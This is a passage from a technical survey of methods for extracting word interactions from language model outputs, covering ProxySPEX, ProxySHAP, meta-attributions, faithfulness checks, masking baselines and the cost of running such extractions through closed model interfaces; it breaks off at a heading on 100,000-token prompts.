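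*KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) replaces averaging with regression. It assigns one coefficient to each interaction and fits the coefficients to the sampled outputs, solving a separate weighted least-squares problem for each order. A simpler version solves one problem for all orders together, but doesn't converge to the Shapley interaction index. Regression is accurate on small inputs, but an input of 1,000 words has 499,500 coefficients for pairs and about 166 million for triples. Ordinary regression needs at least as many outputs as coefficients. For pairs alone, the matrix of the equations would take about 2 terabytes of memory.

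### How ProxySPEX works

ProxySPEX, the method of Butler and colleagues, never lists the candidate sets. It has four steps:

1. Draw random masks that keep each word with a probability of one half, and run the model on each.
2. Train gradient-boosted trees to predict the output from the mask. A decision tree makes its prediction by checking whether particular words are present, one after another. Boosting adds up hundreds or thousands of such trees, each trained on the errors that the earlier ones left.
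3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees.
4. Keep only the largest coefficients. As an option, re-estimate them by regression on the same outputs if that improves predictions on held-out masks.

Step 3 is exact and takes no model calls. The calculation starts at the ends of the branches and works back to the top. At each split, each set of words has one value from each branch. Half the sum of these two values is the set's new value, and half their difference is the value for the set plus the word at the split.

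A tree can reproduce the "never fails" example by checking "never" first and then "fails". When "never" is masked, the two leaves are 0 and −2, which gives coefficients of −1 for the empty set and 1 for "fails". When "never" is kept, the leaves are −1 and 1, which gives coefficients of 0 and −1. Combining the two branches gives −0.5 for the empty set, −0.5 for "never", 0 for "fails" and 1 for the pair, the same coefficients as before. With several trees, the analyst adds up their coefficients.

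A tree of depth d can have up to about 4^d non-zero coefficients, so the full list may be very long. On film reviews and captioned images, Butler and colleagues found that about 200 coefficients matched the faithfulness of a much longer list.

### How hierarchical the interactions are

Trees choose one word at a time, so they are likely to find a large set only if some of its smaller subsets already help to predict the output. Butler and colleagues measure this with the direct subset rate. For each set with one of the k largest Fourier coefficients, they form every subset that leaves out exactly one word and compute the share of these subsets that also have one of the k largest coefficients. The rate is the average of these shares, with the empty set's share counted as 1.

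In "never fails", the three largest coefficients belong to the pair, to "never" and to the empty set. The empty set and "never" each score 1. The pair scores ½ because only "never" is on the list. The rate is 2.5/3, or 83%.

Butler and colleagues found rates above 80% for every k they tried. They used 20 inputs from each of two tasks, film reviews and captioned images, and ran SPEX until its R² exceeded 0.9. The inputs were too long for an exact calculation, so the rates describe the coefficients that SPEX recovered. The models were DistilBERT and CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits an image. Neither generates text, so this is weak evidence about large language models in general.

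A rate of 80% is also easier to reach than it sounds, because any one-word set scores 1 as long as the empty set is on the list. For example, the 100 largest coefficients might belong to the empty set, 60 single words and 39 pairs. If only one word of each pair is on the list by itself, each pair scores 0.5 and the rate is still 80.5%.

For trees, though, one word of each pair is enough, because a tree can split on that word first and find the other in the next split. A more relevant measure is the share of sets that an analyst can build one word at a time, in some order, with every intermediate set also on the list. Butler and colleagues report that this share was close to 100%. The share of sets with all their subsets on the list was lower and fell somewhat as k grew.

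These figures apply only to Fourier coefficients. In Fourier terms, an isolated AND effect like that of "green hand" counts as perfectly hierarchical, although neither word has an AND effect of its own. This helps the trees, but it doesn't mean that a model builds complex concepts out of simpler ones.

### Accuracy and number of calls

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on four datasets, setting the number of calls at 2, 4, 6 or 8 times n·log₂(n). They base this rule loosely on results from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements.

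| Dataset | Variables n | Examples | Calls at 2 × n·log₂(n) | Calls at 8 × n·log₂(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (film reviews) | 256–512 words | 20 | 4,096–9,216 | 16,384–36,864 |
| DROP (questions on a paragraph) | 256–512 words | 50 | 4,096–9,216 | 16,384–36,864 |
| HotpotQA (questions on several articles) | 64–128 sentences | 50 | 768–1,792 | 3,072–7,168 |
| MS-COCO (captioned images) | 60–85 patches and words | 50 | 709–1,090 | 2,835–4,358 |

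The model for film reviews was again DistilBERT, and the model for images was CLIP. Llama models were used for HotpotQA and DROP, but the paper gives their size as 8 billion parameters in the main text and 3 billion in the appendix.

The main comparison was with the LASSO, which fit one weight per variable. On 1,000 new masks per example, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful on average across the datasets, depending on the number of calls. As the number of calls grew, the LASSO soon stopped improving, while ProxySPEX continued to. One would expect this if the additional calls revealed interactions, which a linear fit can't represent. In a removal test like the one for SPEX, the variables ProxySPEX chose had over 20% more influence on the output.

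The paper's best-known claim is that ProxySPEX reaches the same faithfulness as SPEX with about ten times fewer calls. The paper demonstrates this on film reviews and captioned images, but gives no such ratio for HotpotQA or DROP, the two datasets with a generative language model. Running time fell by less, about threefold with DistilBERT and fivefold with CLIP, because training the trees takes time too. Calls to a larger model take longer, so the saving in time should come closer to the saving in calls.

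Besides words, Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to a model's attention heads and to the 50,000 training images of an image classifier. For the images, a mask removes about half of the training set, and a "model call" means training a new classifier on the rest. They had 300,000 such results from earlier work, which is only 0.38 times n·log₂(n) for n = 50,000. ProxySPEX found pairs of near-duplicate images whose joint influence was less than the sum of their separate influences. These examples look plausible, but they don't show how many important pairs the method missed.

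### ProxySHAP and the error of the proxy

Even a perfect reading of the trees gives the interactions of the trees, which differ from the model's wherever the trees predict badly. ProxySHAP, the algorithm of Thies and colleagues, is an attempt to correct this. The Shapley interaction index is linear in the outputs, so for any proxy

index for the model = index for the proxy + index for the proxy's errors

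ProxySHAP calculates the first term on the right exactly and estimates the second by averaging, in the same way as SHAP-IQ.

For the exact part, it treats each leaf of a tree separately. A leaf applies to all inputs that keep certain words and mask certain others. If its path doesn't check every word in S, the leaf contributes nothing to the index of S. Otherwise it contributes its value times

(−1)^u / [(a + b + 1) · C(a + b, a)]

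where u is the number of words in S that the leaf requires to be masked, and a and b are the numbers of other words that it requires to be kept and masked. In the "never fails" tree, the four leaves contribute 0, −0.5, 1 and 0.5 to the index of "never". Their sum is 1, the Shapley value calculated earlier.

The direct method's work for one set grows in proportion to the size of the trees, whereas the Fourier route's work can grow as 4^d. In tests on nine datasets, the direct method was usually between two and more than 10,000 times faster. Most sets need no work because their words never appear on the same path. With 2,000 trees of depth three, at most 8,000 of the 166 million triples in a 1,000-word prompt can have a non-zero index. But the speed matters less when the language model is slow. Thies and colleagues found that ProxySHAP's runtime advantage over ProxySPEX shrank as they raised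 the assumed time per model call to 100 milliseconds.

The correction for the proxy's errors has the same weakness as any average over random masks. Its variance also grows as n^(k−1)/m, although the errors of a good proxy are smaller than the outputs themselves. Suppose that the largest error is a tenth of the largest output. For triples in a 1,000-word prompt with 10,000 calls, the standard deviation then falls from around ten times the largest output to around the largest output itself, still far too much to be useful. (The bound applies only approximately here, because ProxySHAP uses the same masks to train the trees and to estimate their errors. Using separate masks gave worse results.)

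The number of calls has to be much larger than n^(k−1) for the correction to help:

| Variables n | Pairs | Sets of three | Sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 30 | 900 | 27,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |

As a rule of thumb, Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for inputs with fewer than 30 variables. In their experiments, it improved estimates of Shapley interactions between pairs on inputs with up to 90 variables if there were enough calls. For sets of three, it made the estimates worse above 30 variables, even with many calls.

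On long prompts, this rule undercuts the method's main theoretical advantage, which is that the corrected estimates are guaranteed to reach the true values once the analyst has run every masked input. Uncorrected estimates are only as accurate as the trees. The correction is therefore useful mainly for prompts slightly too long to analyze exactly.

### What the 54 datasets cover

Thies and colleagues compared ProxySHAP with ProxySPEX, KernelSHAP-IQ, SHAP-IQ and other methods on 54 datasets. They measured the squared error of the estimated interactions relative to the size of the true ones, averaged over 30 inputs per dataset. ProxySHAP usually had the lowest error, often by several orders of magnitude. KernelSHAP-IQ sometimes did better on pairs when there were about 30 variables and many calls.

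Only one of the 54 datasets involves language. It consists of film reviews with 14 variables each, again classified by DistilBERT, and exact extraction takes just 16,384 calls per review. Another 46 datasets contain tabular data such as house prices or credit records.

The results for large n also come from tabular data. Three datasets have more than 1,000 variables, and the models explained there are themselves gradient-boosted trees. These models were chosen because their true interactions are easy to calculate, but a proxy made of trees has an advantage when it imitates other trees. The explained models are also trees in 24 of the 25 datasets with more than 25 variables. The exception is a neural network that classifies molecules using 35 variables.

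Thies and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and point to good results on models that aren't trees. The most relevant is a test on CLIP, using 200 captioned images with about 60 to 72 variables each. The true interactions were unknown, so the team inserted and deleted variables in the order given by each explanation's ranking and measured how much the score changed. ProxySHAP did better than both ProxySPEX and a regression method designed for this task. The correction didn't improve the results there, and it made the calculation about ten times slower.

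For long prompts, the evidence for tree proxies comes mostly from the Llama experiments of Butler and colleagues, which measure how well a proxy predicts the outputs, not whether its individual interactions are correct. The tree settings also matter. Above 1,000 variables, 2,000 trees of depth three did much better than the default of 100 trees of depth six.

### Methods that stop at pairs

Limiting the search to pairs avoids the worst growth in the number of sets, and a method with access to the model's internals can get more information from each call. In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) start with any method that gives each word one score, then measure how that score changes when other words are removed. They average the change over contexts, as a Shapley value does, and call the result a meta-attribution.

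In the "never fails" example, with Shapley values as the scores, "never" scores −1 when "fails" is masked and 1 when both words are present, so the meta-attribution from "fails" to "never" is 2. Masking "never" instead gives "fails" a score of −2, which rises to 0 when both words are present, so the meta-attribution from "never" to "fails" is also 2. The two add up to the pair's effect of 4. Each word's full score is the sum of its own effect and the other word's influence: 1 = −1 + 2 for "never" and 0 = −2 + 2 for "fails".

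With other scoring methods, the two directions can differ. For the language model Gemma 3, Baniecki and colleagues used AttnLRP, which traces the output back through the layers to the input words. A single pass scores every word, so one masked input contributes to every pair. In a prompt about a vegan recipe, the strongest pairs included "is" with "vegan" and "honey" with "butter". In a radiology prompt, "pulmonary" scored higher when "embolism" was present.

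They also checked how many human-labeled interactions between two words, such as negations, the method recovered. They describe these language-model results as a qualitative showcase of a few prompts and say a proper comparison would need to measure faithfulness. Their evidence on image–text models is stronger. In one test, they combined four pictures into a grid and measured how much of the interaction between words and image patches fell on the correct picture. When the text named all four objects, ordinary scores for CLIP reached 0.25, the same as chance, while meta-attributions reached 0.84 to 0.90.

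Scoring only pairs can make a three-word interaction look like three pairwise ones. If three words have a joint effect of 3 and nothing else matters, Shapley-based meta-attributions give each of the three pairs a total of 1, exactly as they would for three separate pair effects of 1. The method also needs access to the network's internals when the scores come from AttnLRP, which rules out closed models. And 1,000 words still have 999,000 directed pairs, too many to read without further selection.

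### What trees miss

A tree proxy has trouble with an interaction when the smaller sets within it have no effect of their own. Suppose a prompt contains the word "not" twice, and the score is 1 if both or neither are present and −1 if only one is. Each "not" raises the score as often as it lowers it, so its average effect is zero. Only the pair has a nonzero Fourier coefficient.

Neither "not" scores better than the other words as a tree's first split. If a tree happens to split on one of them, its next split can reveal the other, so thousands of trees have some chance of finding the pair. If five words interact in this way, a tree would have to split on four of them by luck along the same path before the fifth made any difference. In a 500-word prompt, four random splits have about a two in a billion chance of doing this.

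Butler and colleagues confirmed the problem in a simulation. They built functions from ten random sets of five variables each, with no coefficients for smaller sets, and the trees predicted them poorly. SPEX suits such functions better because it decodes each coefficient separately.

An AND effect changes the average output associated with each of its words, but this change shrinks as the number of words grows. If k words have a joint effect of 1 and each word has an even chance of being kept, keeping any one of them raises the average output by 1/2^(k−1). That is 0.06 for five words, 0.016 for seven and 0.002 for ten. With 20,000 masks and outputs that have a standard deviation of 1, the sampling error of such a difference is about 0.014. A tree could detect the five-word effect but not the ten-word effect, which is much smaller than the sampling error.

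The analyst can strengthen these traces by drawing masks so that every number of kept words is equally likely, as in ProxySHAP. One mask in eleven then keeps all ten words, compared with one in 1,024 when each word has an even chance of being kept. Each of the ten words now appears to raise the average output by 0.18. But a mask that keeps one word tends to keep most of the others, so a word that plays no part in the interaction also appears to raise the average output, by 0.15. The difference of 0.03 is only about twice the sampling error, so the trees could still easily start with the wrong words.

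## Checking whether an approximate extraction is right

An extraction from a 1,000-word prompt returns a list of word sets and their effects. Nobody can calculate the exact list to compare it with, so analysts have to rely on partial checks. The most common check, R² on random masks, is weakest for interactions of many words, which are also the hardest to find.

### Comparison with exact values

On a short input, the analyst can run the model on every masked version, compute the true interactions and compare them with the estimates. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* does this for inputs of up to 25 variables. It measures the relative squared error, which large effects dominate. If the true effects are 4, 1 and 1 and a method finds only the 4, the error is (1 + 1)/(16 + 1 + 1), or 11%, even though the method missed two of the three interactions.

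Good results on short inputs may not carry over to long ones. An input of 20 words has 190 pairs, so 20,000 calls provide about 100 outputs per pair. With 1,000 words, the same number of calls provides one output for every 25 pairs.

The exact calculation can still test part of a long prompt. The analyst picks ten words from the extracted interactions, keeps the other 990 in place and runs all 1,024 combinations. The exact effects should match those the surrogate predicts for the same inputs. After a SPEX run of 43,008 calls, this adds about 2% more calls. It tests the surrogate on inputs close to the full prompt, but it can't reveal interactions among words the analyst didn't pick.

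### What R² misses

R² compares the surrogate's predictions with the model's outputs on new masks:

R² = 1 − Σ (output − prediction)² / Σ (output − average output)²

A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. This check works for prompts of any length, but for long prompts it doesn't test the surrogate near the full prompt, which is the input the analyst wants to explain. In Kang and colleagues' 10,000 test masks, each word has a 50% chance of being kept. For a 1,000-word prompt, a mask therefore keeps about 500 words, with a standard deviation of about 16, and only one mask in several billion would keep 600 or more.

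An AND interaction among five words is active in 3% of these masks, and one among ten words is active in 0.1%, or about ten of the 10,000. If ten words each add 1 to the score on their own and some other words have a joint effect, the surrogate gets the ten words' effects and the average output right but leaves out the joint effect.

| Words in the missed interaction | Masks in which it is active | R² if its effect is 1 | R² if its effect is 5 |
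|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| 7 | 0.8% | 0.997 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.9996 | 0.99 |

In the last column, the missed interaction accounts for 5 of the full prompt's score of 15. A surrogate with an R² of 0.99 can be wrong by a third on the full prompt, which is the one being explained.

The analyst should also measure R² at other masking rates. If each word has a 90% chance of staying, the ten-word interaction is active in 35% of the masks, and the R² of the same surrogate falls from 0.99 to about −0.3, which is worse than always predicting the average. The analyst should report R² separately for each rate, because a pooled R² would depend on how many masks came from each.

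A low R² is harder to interpret, because the surrogate may contain only real interactions but miss hundreds of small ones. A high R² doesn't guarantee that the AND effects are correct either. In the earlier example of a missing Fourier coefficient, a surrogate with an R² of 97% produced 30 false interactions.

### Removing the top-ranked words

Removal tests start from the full prompt, so they measure some of what R² misses. Kang and colleagues' version divides the change in output by the full prompt's score, which makes the result unstable when that score is close to zero. For example, a change of 1 gives a result of 0.1 if the full prompt's score is 10, but 10 if it is 0.1.

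A large change in the model's output shows that the chosen words matter, but not that they interact, since words that each have a strong effect on their own could produce an equally large change. Redundant evidence can also make a correct explanation score badly. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tests explanations of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models by replacing prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the most important. The test assumes that the original answer becomes less probable as important sentences are removed. If either of two sentences is enough for the answer, removing one changes nothing, so the score doesn't improve until the other is removed too.

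An explanation can also get a high removal score while missing many of the words that matter. In *DMDIntel* (2026), removing the words chosen by Integrated Gradients, a method that uses the model's gradients, caused large drops in accuracy on the hate-speech dataset HateXplain. But the method had low recall because it often picked a few toxic keywords and missed words whose importance depended on context.

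Comparisons between methods are fair only if each method removes the same amount of information from the prompt. Some tests weaken tokens in proportion to their scores instead of removing them. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method can then do better because it leaves more information in the prompt. The paper rescales the scores so that every method retains the same expected amount.

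*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) rejects tests of this kind for language models altogether, because a model may ignore the text and answer from what it learned in training. That objection seems too strong for interaction extraction, because two model calls are enough to check for the problem. If the model ignores the text, the full and the fully masked prompt will get similar scores. Without this comparison, a researcher could publish a list of the strongest interactions when all of them are tiny.

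### Agreement with people

Kang and colleagues' check against the sentences people marked in HotpotQA is at least hard to pass by luck. If people marked three of 128 sentences, a random set would score 2.3% on average. But the check works only where annotations exist.

Without annotations, the analyst judges whether an interaction makes sense. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, and the model chose the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. Using SPEX, they found a negative interaction between both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", which they take as a sign that the model is overfitted to the original puzzle. This is plausible, but people are good at inventing explanations for any four words. A stricter test would be to rewrite the puzzle with the same logic but without those words. If the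 explanation is right, the model should make the mistake less often.

### Planted interactions

Analysts can test an extraction method on a function they built themselves, because they know its interactions at any input length. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* includes synthetic functions with randomly drawn AND effects, and Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues ran similar simulations. These tests show which sets a method finds, misses or reports falsely. They also show where it fails. For example, Butler and colleagues' trees couldn't predict sets of five variables that had no smaller effects inside them. But a random function has none of the irregularities of a language model's outputs, so success on it shows only that the algorithm works under its own assumptions.

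A more realistic test is to train a network on data designed so that the right answer is known in advance. Li and Zhang coloured a set of bird photographs so that every bird was blue and every background red, then trained three image classifiers on them. Colour alone was enough to solve the task, so the networks did not need to combine image patches. As expected, interactions of three or more patches made up a smaller share of the total strength than in networks trained on the original photographs.

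A similar test for language models would put a rule into a long prompt, such as an instruction to answer "yes" only if the text mentions both a red door and a blue car. Four calls, one for each combination of the two phrases being present or absent, show whether the model follows the rule. The extraction should then find the two phrases among a thousand words. The rule has to stay unmasked, because otherwise its words become part of the interaction, which may then be too large to find.

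### Repeating the extraction

Running the extraction again with new masks shows how much of the list depends on chance. Two random lists of 100 pairs from a 1,000-word prompt would share 0.02 pairs on average, so even ten shared pairs would be strong evidence that the method isn't choosing pairs at random. Chen and colleagues' repeated runs overlapped by 11% to 21%, but this was much less reassuring because the inputs were short.

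Agreement between runs doesn't rule out errors that both runs make. Two sets of trees can miss the same interaction for the same reason, and SPEX with the same settings will have trouble with sets of more than five words in every run. Running a different method is a better test for such errors than rerunning the same method with new masks.

Repeating the extraction with slightly different wording tests whether the explanation applies beyond one exact prompt. The August 2026 study of prompt templates found that it often doesn't, even when the model's answer stays the same. The baseline that replaces masked words is the remaining choice to vary.

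### Interactions as reactions to damage

Language models rarely encounter text with half its words blanked out. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) warns that inputs unlike the training data can make an otherwise sound method unfaithful. Interactions computed from such text may describe how the model reacts to the blanks instead of how it processes the prompt.

For example, suppose a model's score on a ten-word input is 1 when at most one word is missing and 0 when two or more are missing. The formula then gives an AND effect of +1 for each of the ten sets of nine words, −9 for the full set, and zero for every other set. The eleven nonzero effects are real properties of the model's outputs, but none of them depends on what the words mean.

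How familiar a masked input is to the model depends on the baseline. BERT and similar models learned to fill in mask tokens, so they have seen masked words before. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues that this makes the mask token a better baseline than the padding token, whose untrained embedding might lie close to that of a real word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) measured the model's output on inputs made only of mask tokens or only of padding tokens, where it should be near zero. At a maximum length of 50 tokens, the output was 0.08 for mask tokens and 0.69 for padding tokens. At a length of one, the two were almost the same, at 1.36 and 1.40. An output near zero shows that a fully masked input favours no answer, but the model may still handle a half-masked sentence abnormally, because BERT's training hid at most about 15% of the tokens at a time.

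Most large language models are autoregressive, meaning they learn to predict the next token from the ones before it, and they never see a mask token. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), zero vectors and padding tokens are unfamiliar inputs to these models, not signals that a word is absent. Kang and colleagues describe masking in terms of a mask token, but they used Llama, an autoregressive model, for two of their three datasets. Chen and colleagues replace the embedding of each masked word with that of a special token, such as the one BERT places at the start of every input. This isn't obviously neutral either, since BERT classifiers usually base their prediction on the output at that token's position.

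Researchers have proposed several ways around the problem:

- **Training for masking.** *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses a model that learned to predict masked tokens at every position, and *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* likewise relies on a model that supports masking. This is the most direct solution, but it doesn't help anyone explain a model that already exists.
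- **Deletion.** Removing a word leaves no strange token behind. But *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that deletion can also take the input away from familiar text, which is why many implementations use a replacement that keeps the length stable.
- **Blocking attention.** *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) leaves every token in place and prevents the rest of the model from attending to the masked ones. Positions and tokens stay the same. The paper masks at most 20% of the context, much less than SPEX does, and the method requires access to the model's internals.
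- **A learned vector.** *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) objects that a zero vector may carry information and trains a replacement vector instead. The training masks as many words as possible while keeping the output close to the original, so the vector suits that goal and may not be neutral in other respects.
- **Sampled words.** *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) describes baselines drawn from a distribution of possible inputs, either independently of the remaining words or conditional on them. Independent draws can produce nonsense. Conditional draws look natural but may restore what the analyst removed: a good language model might fill the gap in "Her acting never … to impress" with "fails".

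The same difficulty arises with images. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared eleven baselines on one image classifier and found that some moved the images much further from familiar inputs than others. Some common baselines also failed to remove the information efficiently, which made rankings in deletion tests unstable. When an image generator filled in the gaps, two different masks could produce nearly the same picture and therefore the same score.

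The evidence for text is somewhat reassuring. *SyntaxShap* (2024) compared blocked attention with random replacement words. The choice made little difference for Mistral 7B, while random words gave slightly less faithful explanations for GPT-2. The ranking of explanation methods stayed the same for both models. But individual interactions can change a lot, and even reverse sign, without changing that ranking.

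No baseline is completely neutral, because an effect always compares a word with its replacement. A practical check is to recalculate the most important interactions with two or three baselines and trust those that persist across them. For ten sets of up to five words, this takes at most 320 calls per baseline, far fewer than repeating the whole extraction.

### Tests of whether interactions are concepts

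An interaction may not qualify as a concept even if it is extracted accurately. Li and Zhang's 2023 paper is still the most systematic attempt to test this. The networks it tested, such as AlexNet and ResNet for images, are now old, and none is a language model.

**Sparsity.** Each input had about 20 to 80 salient interactions by the 5% threshold.

**Transfer between inputs.** For each category, Li and Zhang compiled a dictionary of the sets that were most often salient, using a 10% threshold for salience. Dictionaries of 30 to 100 sets usually covered more than 60% to 80% of an input's salient interactions. The motorbikes in their 3D data have nine labelled parts and therefore 512 possible sets, so a random dictionary of 30 to 100 sets would cover 6% to 20% of a motorbike's salient interactions.

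One test measured how well interactions transfer between two networks trained for the same task with different starting weights or different architectures. The share of one network's salient interactions that were also salient in the other rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 as the first network's list was restricted to stronger effects. For random lists of the same size, the share was usually below 0.05.

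**Discrimination** is the share of inputs in which a set's effect has its more common sign, counting only inputs of one category in which the effect is salient. The average, weighted by how often each set was salient, was usually above 0.8. The lowest possible value is 0.5, and random signs would give about 0.62 for a set salient in ten inputs and 0.75 for one salient in two. The result is therefore better than chance for common sets but weak evidence for rare ones.

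Their best argument comes from networks that should fail the tests. When they assigned random labels to part of the training data or added noise to the inputs, the dictionaries covered fewer interactions and the signs became less consistent. The interaction effects in these networks still add up exactly to the output, so the tests measure something that this sum doesn't guarantee.

But the model that breaks down when two words are missing would pass all four tests. It has only eleven non-zero effects, which involve the same sets and have the same signs on every input and in any other network with the same weakness. Li and Zhang's baselines don't rule out such reactions. In the tabular data, they replaced masked values with the average over all samples, which for a tic-tac-toe square is not a cross, a nought or an empty square.

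In 2024, Chen and colleagues extended the test of transfer between models to language. They used 200 film-review sentences for two BERT models. For LLaMA and OPT-1.3B, they used the openings of SQuAD passages, usually the first 30 words, with the next word as the target. Interactions among a few words were more likely to be shared than interactions among many. LLaMA shared more with Aquila-7B, a language model of similar size, than with the larger BERT. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at discarding wrongly learned interactions, which would explain why two small models share less.

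They regard shared interactions as more faithful and unshared ones as possible reactions to unfamiliar inputs. It is doubtful that shared interactions are more faithful, since models trained on similar text may also react to damaged inputs in similar ways. Their method also builds in some agreement. Its objective favours shared effects, and it assumes that both models divide their outputs between AND and OR effects in a similar way, with a limit on how far each may depart from the common division. Applying the joint extraction to one real model and one with shuffled outputs would show how much agreement the method produces by itself.

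These results and the June 2026 comparison of language models all come from exact extractions. Of the four tests, only sparsity has a counterpart in the work on long prompts, where short lists of Fourier coefficients predict part of the output. The evidence presented for SPEX, ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP covers prediction and removal, but not transfer between models or consistency of sign. It would be straightforward to test transfer by running the same extraction on two models with the same long prompt and comparing the lists. Consistency of sign is harder to test because two long prompts rarely share the same words in the same roles, though a set of forms or contracts with matching clauses would work.

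| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The surrogate misses a large interaction of many words | R² is high on half-masked prompts but drops on prompts that keep 90% of the words |
| The conversion produces false AND effects | Effects calculated from the definition differ from the converted ones |
| The list depends on chance | A second run with new masks or starting values gives a different list |
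| The effect is a reaction to damage | It vanishes or changes sign with another baseline |
| The effect depends on the exact wording | It changes after a small edit to the rest of the prompt |
| The model ignores the text | The full and the fully masked prompt get nearly the same score |
| The explanation is plausible but wrong | The answer stays the same when the analyst removes or rewords the supposed cause |

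## Running an extraction on a frontier model

To run an extraction on a closed model, an analyst sends thousands of masked prompts to the developer's interface and needs one number back for each. Sending them is easy and, for a prompt of 1,000 words, fairly cheap, but some of the most capable models don't return token probabilities, which makes the number harder to get.

### What the interface returns

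Interfaces that return probabilities typically give them for the tokens the model writes and a few likely alternatives. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted a working request for the 20 likeliest tokens at each position from GPT-4.1 nano. Twenty tokens are enough for a question with a one-word answer. If the target word isn't among them, its probability is at most 1/21 and its log-odds are at most about −3, but the analyst doesn't know the exact value.

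An answer of several tokens is more difficult. Kang and colleagues' score for long answers requires the probability of the original answer on every masked prompt. But the model may give a different answer to a masked prompt, and the interface then returns the probabilities of that answer instead. OpenAI's older Completions interface could score text supplied by the caller, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists that interface as unsupported for the model.

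Reasoning models write intermediate text, usually hidden from the user, before they answer. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, a request can ask for token probabilities only if the reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so an analyst can't get probabilities from those two. In another forum thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reported getting probabilities from these two older models with reasoning off, but an empty list when the request also enforced a fixed output format. It therefore seems safer to ask for a one-word answer in the prompt than to enforce the format.

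These restrictions don't apply to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. An analyst who runs one on their own hardware can read the probability of any token, score any fixed answer and mask words by replacing their embeddings. A closed interface accepts only text, so the analyst has to replace a masked word with a written placeholder.

### Estimating a probability by sampling

Without token probabilities, the analyst can run the same masked prompt r times and count how often the target answer appears. If its true probability is p, the standard error of this share is

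√(p(1 − p) / r)

For p = 0.5 and 100 runs, the error is 0.05. Halving it takes four times as many runs. An exact ten-word extraction with 100 runs per masked prompt takes 102,400 calls. Even then, the error can still reach 0.1 for the AND effect of a pair of words and 1.6 for the AND effect of all ten.

Log-odds are harder to estimate when p is small. If p is 0.01, there is a 37% chance that the target answer never appears in 100 runs, which would make the estimated log-odds minus infinity. The analyst will usually have to use the probability as the value function instead, and this changes the interactions. Suppose the log-odds are −4 without two words and each word adds 2. The words don't interact in log-odds, but the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.12 with either word alone and to 0.50 with both, so the pair has an AND effect of 0.28 when probability is the value function.

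Running each masked prompt 100 times is also wasteful if the method averages over masks. When a Fourier coefficient is estimated as a simple average over 20,000 random masks, each run once, sampling the model's outputs adds an error of at most 0.0035. Running 200 masks 100 times each takes the same number of calls and gives the same sampling error, but covers far fewer combinations of words. But SPEX averages only 256 outputs in each bin, so single runs would add an error of up to 0.03 to each bin, enough to hide small coefficients.

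Single runs also make R² hard to interpret. If p is 0.3 on half of the masked prompts and 0.7 on the rest, a surrogate that predicts p perfectly has an R² of only 16% against single yes-or-no answers. To check faithfulness, the analyst should set aside some masks and run each one many times. A hundred test masks with 100 runs each would add 10,000 calls.

According to OpenAI's guide, developers also have to remove the sampling settings when reasoning is on, so the analyst is left with the defaults. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a forum user says earlier models accepted only 0.98 for one of these settings, top_p. That value cuts off the least likely 2% of the probability at each token. With such a cutoff, a rare answer might never appear, however often the analyst runs the prompt.

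### The price of 1,000 words

Take a prompt of 1,000 words in which each word is a variable and, for simplicity, one token. ProxySPEX's rule of 2 to 8 times n·log₂(n) gives about 20,000 to 80,000 calls, and SPEX's 43,008 calls fall within that range. The calls use 20 to 80 million input tokens, which cost $80 to $320 at $4 per million. OpenAI's *Pricing* gives $4 as the promotional price of GPT-5.6 Sol, available at least until 21 November 2026. Other models cost more or less:

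| Model | Input price per million tokens | 20,000 calls | 80,000 calls | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $200 | $800 | no |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $40 | $160 | only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $2 | $8 | only with reasoning off |
| GPT-4o mini | $0.15 | $3 | $12 | yes |

English text has more tokens than words, so real costs would be perhaps a third higher. One-token answers add less than a dollar in total on GPT-6 Sol, at OpenAI's price of $10 per million output tokens. OpenAI charges half price for batches of requests that can wait. The discount suits SPEX and ProxySPEX but not adaptive searches, whose calls run mostly in sequence.

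The table leaves out the largest cost for Astra, which is the reasoning it has to generate before it answers. Its output costs $50 per million tokens. At 500 tokens of reasoning per call, running each masked prompt once costs $700 to $2,800 in total, and running each 100 times costs $70,000 to $280,000.

In June 2026, Lou and colleagues said they left out larger models and closed frontier models because of the computation required. For closed models, the price of the calls can't have been much of an obstacle. Their 40 prompts with ten variables each need 40,960 calls per model, which would cost about $8 on GPT-6 Sol, or $41 on Astra before reasoning, at an assumed 100 tokens per prompt. The bigger problem is that their procedure replaces embeddings and ranks every candidate token in both models, which OpenAI's interface doesn't allow. An analyst would have to change both steps to include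 a closed model. Their results still don't show whether larger models agree as much as the ones they tested.

### A prompt of 100,000 tokens

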